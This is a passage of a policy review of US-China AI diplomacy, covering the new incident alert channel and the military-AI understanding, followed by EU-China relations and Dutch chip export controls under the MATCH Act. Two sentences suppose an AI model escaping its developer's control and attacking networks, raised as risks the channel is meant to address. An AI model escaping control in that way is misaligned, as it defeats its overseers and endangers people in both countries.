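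Hass, McElveen and McElwee had not expected the visit. In their January 2025 playbook, they wrote that in the environment of the time it was "hard to imagine" a US leader hosting Xi for a state visit, because American leaders had become too wary of giving Chinese leaders ceremony without concessions in return. Trump, who took office five days after the playbook came out, was much less wary. This supports their view that leaders can make room for cooperation, but it also suggests that they overestimated how lasting the hostility of the Biden years would be. A later president could reverse the change just as quickly.

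Bessent gave the clearest account of the dialogue's purpose in a November 10 speech, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

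It is also unclear who in Beijing runs the dialogue. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. On October 8, a reporter asked the ministry's spokeswoman when the new dialogue would first meet, and she referred him to "the competent department", according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). If that means the commerce ministry or the trade negotiators, the talks have moved to officials who mainly handle tariffs and export controls. They have the authority to make deals, but they may also be more tempted to use AI safety as a bargaining chip.

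Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording left the scope uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out most uses of AI in war. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

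As of December 5, neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of talks. The restarted talks have produced one exchange during trade negotiations, an incident channel with no public operating rules and, according to Bessent, an understanding about military AI. Conditions should be unusually good by the standard of the playbook's second recommendation, because Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If officials have not settled who answers the incident channel by then, frequent summits are not forcing much action on AI.

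### How AI differs from smallpox and farming

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) compares AI risk to a pathogen, which is the comparison that would best fit the playbook. It works for some dangers, including a model that escapes its developer's control or helps criminals attack a hospital. Such a model could hurt people in either country, and both governments would want to know about it early.

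But the United States and China are competing over AI itself, since both want the better models and the military advantages that come with them. The United States and the Soviet Union were not competing over smallpox eradication when they cooperated on it. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly developed the virus as a weapon while supporting its eradication. The cooperation eliminated the disease but did not restrain this secret work, and an AI safety agreement could also fail to restrain what a partner does in secret.

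Of the four case studies, arms control is the closest to AI, because those rivals were also negotiating over the source of their power. But AI agreements are harder to verify. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping site, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Promises about how a government will use AI are even harder to check, which is a serious problem for the Shenzhen understanding.

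AI also lacks a venue like the World Health Organization, where Soviet and American doctors could work together day to day. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now this leaves mainly bilateral talks. Such talks are enough to set up an incident channel, as they were for cooperation on fentanyl, but common testing standards would also require the participation of other countries and the companies that build the models.

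AI meets the fourth recommendation better. Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS had been holding track 2 talks on AI for more than four years before the governments met in Geneva. Officials who want to define a serious incident can therefore consult people who have discussed such questions with each other for years.

### Whether the talks are worth having

Some sceptics still want the talks to continue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on China's AI industry. On this view, the American lead is the main protection against dangerous Chinese AI, so Washington should discuss a few shared risks and concede nothing on chips. Bessent similarly calls the lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and says competition does not affect the understanding on military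 AI.

Others doubt that much will come of the talks. Just before the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement in *AI Safety*. They were mostly right, as the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, still want the two governments to talk regularly. This would have some value even if early meetings achieve little, because officials in a crisis will find it easier to believe a warning from someone they already know.

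The case for wider talks comes partly from people involved in the unofficial ones. Xiao Qian of CISS argues that the two countries can build AI safety despite their distrust, and Hass published a roadmap for the official dialogue with Graham Webster in January 2024, a year before the playbook. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) go further and argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is rational for each country. Whether it is depends on how each government values winning. If an unrestrained race would endanger even the winner, each is better off holding back as long as the other does. If the winner would gain a lasting advantage at tolerable risk, each has a reason to race whatever the other does. Trump seems closer to the second view. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted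 to preserve American leadership.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead anyway. This is some evidence against the fear that dialogue weakens competition. Pressure and talks can evidently coexist, as McGuire and the playbook suppose.

Maximum pressure is harder to combine with the incident channel. To use the channel, a government has to tell its rival about an embarrassing failure, perhaps before anyone else has noticed. If a Chinese model escaped and began attacking foreign networks, Beijing would have to consider whether Washington would use its warning to justify more sanctions. It might well keep quiet, and the United States would lose hours or days to protect itself. A narrow agenda still looks like the better choice, since the playbook's successes mostly involved specific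 tasks and a wide agenda would soon run into chip controls. But Washington would get more from a narrow agenda if it promised not to use information from the channel to justify new restrictions, and Beijing would have to make the same promise.

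## Europe, rising states and allied coordination on China

American technology restrictions achieve little if Chinese buyers can get the same goods elsewhere, so Washington needs cooperation from other governments, including several in Europe. McElwee's most detailed piece on Europe's dealings with Beijing is CSIS's *A Muted EU-China Summit*, which she wrote alone in December 2023. It is mainly about diplomacy and trade, but it helps explain why Europe had become more willing to restrict business with China and why Beijing misunderstood the reasons.

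### The December 2023 summit

On December 7, 2023, Ursula von der Leyen and Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in Beijing. It was the first in-person EU-China summit since 2019, and it ended without a joint statement.

McElwee gives two main reasons for the bad mood. One was Russia's war in Ukraine. European leaders wanted Beijing to restrain Moscow, but the two had grown closer. The EU's sanctions envoy had estimated that up to 70 percent of the high-technology imports Russia was using on the battlefield came through China.

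The other was trade, where European companies complained about Chinese subsidies, poor market access and pressure to hand over technology. China was also investing heavily in manufacturing to make up for slow growth at home. Europe was particularly exposed to the resulting exports of renewable energy products because it needed them for its green transition, while countries such as the United States limited their entry.

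Before the summit, Beijing offered visa-free travel to citizens of five EU countries and dropped most of the trade measures it had imposed to punish Lithuania over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. McElwee thought these steps were too small to repair the relationship, and noted that China's slowing economy gave Beijing its own reasons to take them.

Beijing was worried about de-risking and had warned EU leaders that it could harm China's technology ambitions. But the EU had not yet decided what the policy would cover. In October 2023 the European Commission had proposed a list of ten critical technologies, with AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as the most sensitive. It was still consulting member states, some of which were sceptical about outbound investment screening, the review of domestic companies' investments abroad. McElwee described the agenda as becoming more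 concrete, but on an unclear timeline.

European coordination remained slow. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review their companies' foreign investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, but did not ask them to block any. National governments also issue their own export licenses, so Brussels cannot simply agree to a technology control with Washington on their behalf.

McElwee lists working groups on cosmetics, financial regulation, wines and spirits, and export controls among the summit's deliverables, but most of the deliverables were already known. The one immediate result was an agreement to resume a dialogue on cultural and educational exchange. She contrasts this with the meeting between Biden and Xi a month earlier, which produced agreements on AI, military communication and fentanyl. The contrast on AI was smaller than it looked, because that agreement led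 to only one round of talks.

### Whose policy is it?

At the summit Xi repeated that relations between China and Europe should be free of foreign interference. The party newspaper Global Times had already warned that foreign forces were trying to sabotage them, and McElwee notes that it meant Washington. She writes that this explanation increasingly frustrated European officials because they had grievances of their own.

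The disagreement matters for technology controls. If Beijing thinks Washington decides European policy, it has little reason to address European complaints about Russia or subsidies, and will do better to encourage European governments to prove their independence by refusing American requests. Those governments will find a control easier to defend at home if it addresses a danger their voters recognise.

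McElwee's more recent writing gives further evidence that Europe has its own reasons for concern about China. *Germany's Economic Rewiring and What It Means for Arizona*, written in July 2026 after McElwee's trip to Berlin and the industrial city of Hagen, describes German firms that once saw China mainly as an export market and now see it as a formidable competitor. German exports to China are at their lowest in a decade, and Germany now buys more advanced goods from China than it sells there. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has accused Beijing of holding down its currency. McElwee attributes much of the change to Chinese industrial subsidies since the mid-2010s, and notes that the Made in China 2025 plan was partly inspired by a German blueprint, Industrie 4.0.

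The post is a travel piece for an Arizona audience and does not discuss AI or export controls, but its trade figures support her 2023 view that European attitudes were hardening for economic reasons. The figures are a better explanation for Europe's interest in limiting Chinese imports than for any interest in limiting its own exports. A German carmaker losing sales to Chinese rivals may want protection, but a Dutch company with eager Chinese customers has no commercial reason to turn them away.

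### What happened after 2023

The July 2025 summit, also held in Beijing, largely matched McElwee's description of the earlier one. The two sides still disagreed about Russia and the trade imbalance, and their only joint statement was on climate change.

However, leverage had shifted in a way she had not anticipated. In 2023 Beijing was worried about what Europe might withhold. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rules applied to buyers everywhere, and the dispute between China and the United States forced some European car parts makers to stop production lines. At the July summit the Europeans sought faster licenses and obtained a mechanism for dealing with delays. Export controls had been listed alongside cosmetics and wine in 2023, but they were now one of the most urgent subjects between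 Europe and China.

The restrictions gave Europe a strong reason to find other suppliers, as one would expect from McElwee's 2023 argument about retaliation. They also made joining American controls riskier, since Beijing had shown how quickly it could hurt European industry.

The United States also became a more difficult partner for Europe. Three days after the July 2025 summit, von der Leyen accepted a deal with Trump that put a 15 percent tariff on most EU exports to the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened further tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, over Greenland, but withdrew the threat within days. In her 2023 analysis, McElwee assumed that Europe's main quarrel was with Beijing. By 2026 European governments were also trying to reduce their exposure to pressure from Washington, which makes it harder for them to grant American requests for help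 with China.

### Why the chip controls need the Dutch

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it leads the market for the older deep ultraviolet machines. The United States makes neither kind, so it cannot keep them out of China just by restricting American toolmakers.

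Trump's first administration pressed the Dutch government not to license exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China, and the company has never shipped one there. When Washington restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it still needed allies to restrict other machines. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the United States acted before securing their help because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to do the same. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to tighten their own controls in early 2023.

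Beijing is partly right to see American influence in Dutch policy on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has security concerns of its own, but it would probably not have acted as early or gone as far without American pressure. McElwee's objection to Beijing's explanation is much stronger on Russia and trade, where European governments had plenty of reasons to act unprompted.

The controls still differ on servicing. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research may not service advanced equipment in restricted Chinese chip factories. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even if they would no longer allow the same machine to be sold, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that experts think China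 would struggle to keep its machines running without this servicing. CNAS (2026) also notes that allied firms can still sell China older lithography machines capable of producing AI chips.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is a bipartisan bill in Congress that would close these gaps. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors, the United States would first try to negotiate matching controls. Allies would have 150 days to show progress, or longer with a waiver.

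If they did not, the Commerce Department would impose the controls unilaterally. According to a release from Senator Kim's office, the department would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American law to foreign-made goods that use American software, technology or components. ASML would find the rule hard to avoid because its San Diego subsidiary makes the light sources for its machines.

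The Dutch government has rejected the US bill to curb ASML's sales. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might stop ASML from doing any business in China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was probably describing the worst case, since CNAS wrote in April that the bill covered sales and servicing for selected Chinese factories.

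Supporters in Congress hope to pass the MATCH Act in December as part of the annual defence bill, Quell reports. Dutch members of parliament have warned Congress in a letter that the act could damage the technological advantage it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking support from other European governments.

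The MPs could be right if ASML lost money that it would have spent on research. But the company expects only about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and it made €5 billion in profit in the third quarter, thanks to demand for AI chips. It could probably keep up its research without the Chinese market. A larger risk is that China would work even harder to build its own machines, though it is already putting more effort into this.

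The Dutch objection to American jurisdiction is harder to answer. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise, that Washington can align the controls of allied governments, "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". Even if the United States can legally stop ASML's engineers from visiting a Chinese factory, it will want Dutch officials to help detect violations and to agree to the next round of controls. Those officials would have less reason to do either if Washington overruled them.

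The bill would also take some bargaining power away from the Dutch. Servicing ASML's machines is one of the few things Europe provides that China needs as badly as European manufacturers need magnets. The Dutch government could threaten to stop the servicing if China held back rare earths again. If an American law had already stopped it, the Dutch could no longer make that threat or offer to keep the servicing going.

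McElwee does not appear to have written about the MATCH Act, but her account of the 2023 summit suggests how Beijing would use it. Every control Washington forces on an ally makes China's claim about American influence more accurate. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in late November that his government was working to stop the bill, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). In 2023 McElwee thought China's foreign policy had undermined its attempts to court Europe, but American pressure now gives Beijing an opening there that its visa waivers did not.

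The sponsors can fairly reply that years of negotiation have left the servicing gap open. A deadline could help, especially if it came with an offer, such as tariff relief or a promise to consult allies before trading away the controls in talks with China. Washington has already relaxed some of its own chip controls as part of its truce with Beijing, so the Dutch might reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales in China when Nvidia may be allowed to sell there.

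### The rising states

Chinese companies can also reach American technology through countries that are neither close US allies nor rivals. McElwee and Jon Alterman, a Middle East specialist at CSIS, edited a volume on these countries, *Fulcrums of Order*, published in December 2025. It focuses on eight "hinge states": Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

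McElwee and Alterman's opening chapter starts with the 2022 UN vote to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, in which 24 countries voted against and 58 abstained. Many of these countries saw Ukraine as Europe's problem and resented the attention it received. China and Russia try to turn such resentment against the United States by presenting themselves as fellow members of a "Global South". The hinge states mostly want good relations with all the large powers. The volume's thesis is that their choices will greatly affect whether the current international order is reformed or breaks down, because each influences its region.

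The editors commissioned specialists to study each country's history, economy, foreign relations and ideas about world order. In CSIS's *Rising States, the Global South, and Great Power Competition* (2025), a conversation between the two editors, McElwee says the specialists found that the countries shared a sense of precarity and urgency, along with growing confidence that they could shape events. The method is good for explaining what each government wants, but less suited to showing that these eight countries matter more than others, because the editors chose them for their importance at the start.

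Alterman, writing with McElwee, recommends that Washington form small coalitions around practical problems, help these countries with their priorities (including technology), give them more say in international institutions and improve its messaging. He also proposes clearer tiers of partnership, with rewards for closer ties and consequences for worse ones. China already ranks its partners, although McElwee concedes that the labels often mean little.

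The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was an early test of such tiers. It sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2025, complaining in part that it had offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Tiers may encourage cooperation if a country can see how to move up, but a government that considers itself a rising power will dislike being ranked. The November 2026 rule on chip shipments has a similar problem, because it requires licenses for two of the eight hinge states, Brazil and Indonesia. Washington has a good reason to stop Chinese firms from renting chips there, but it will have to approve legitimate orders quickly if it also wants to be these countries' technology partner.

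The UAE shows how the US can use access to its technology to draw countries away from Chinese suppliers. In 2021, talks on selling the UAE F-35 fighter jets stalled because it would not give up a 5G network built by Huawei. Later, the Emirati AI company G42 reportedly removed up to $2 billion worth of Huawei equipment from its data centres, partly to comply with US export controls and attract partners such as Microsoft. Alterman's chapter, which CSIS also published separately as *The United Arab Emirates*, cautions that the break may be incomplete. G42's Chinese investments may simply have moved to another Abu Dhabi fund, and the state telecoms company still works with Huawei as well as with Microsoft and Amazon.

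A company can replace the servers in its data centres more easily than a country can replace its mobile network, and the UAE did not have to give up Huawei everywhere to get what G42 wanted. The G42 case therefore does not establish that AI chips gave Washington more leverage than fighter jets.
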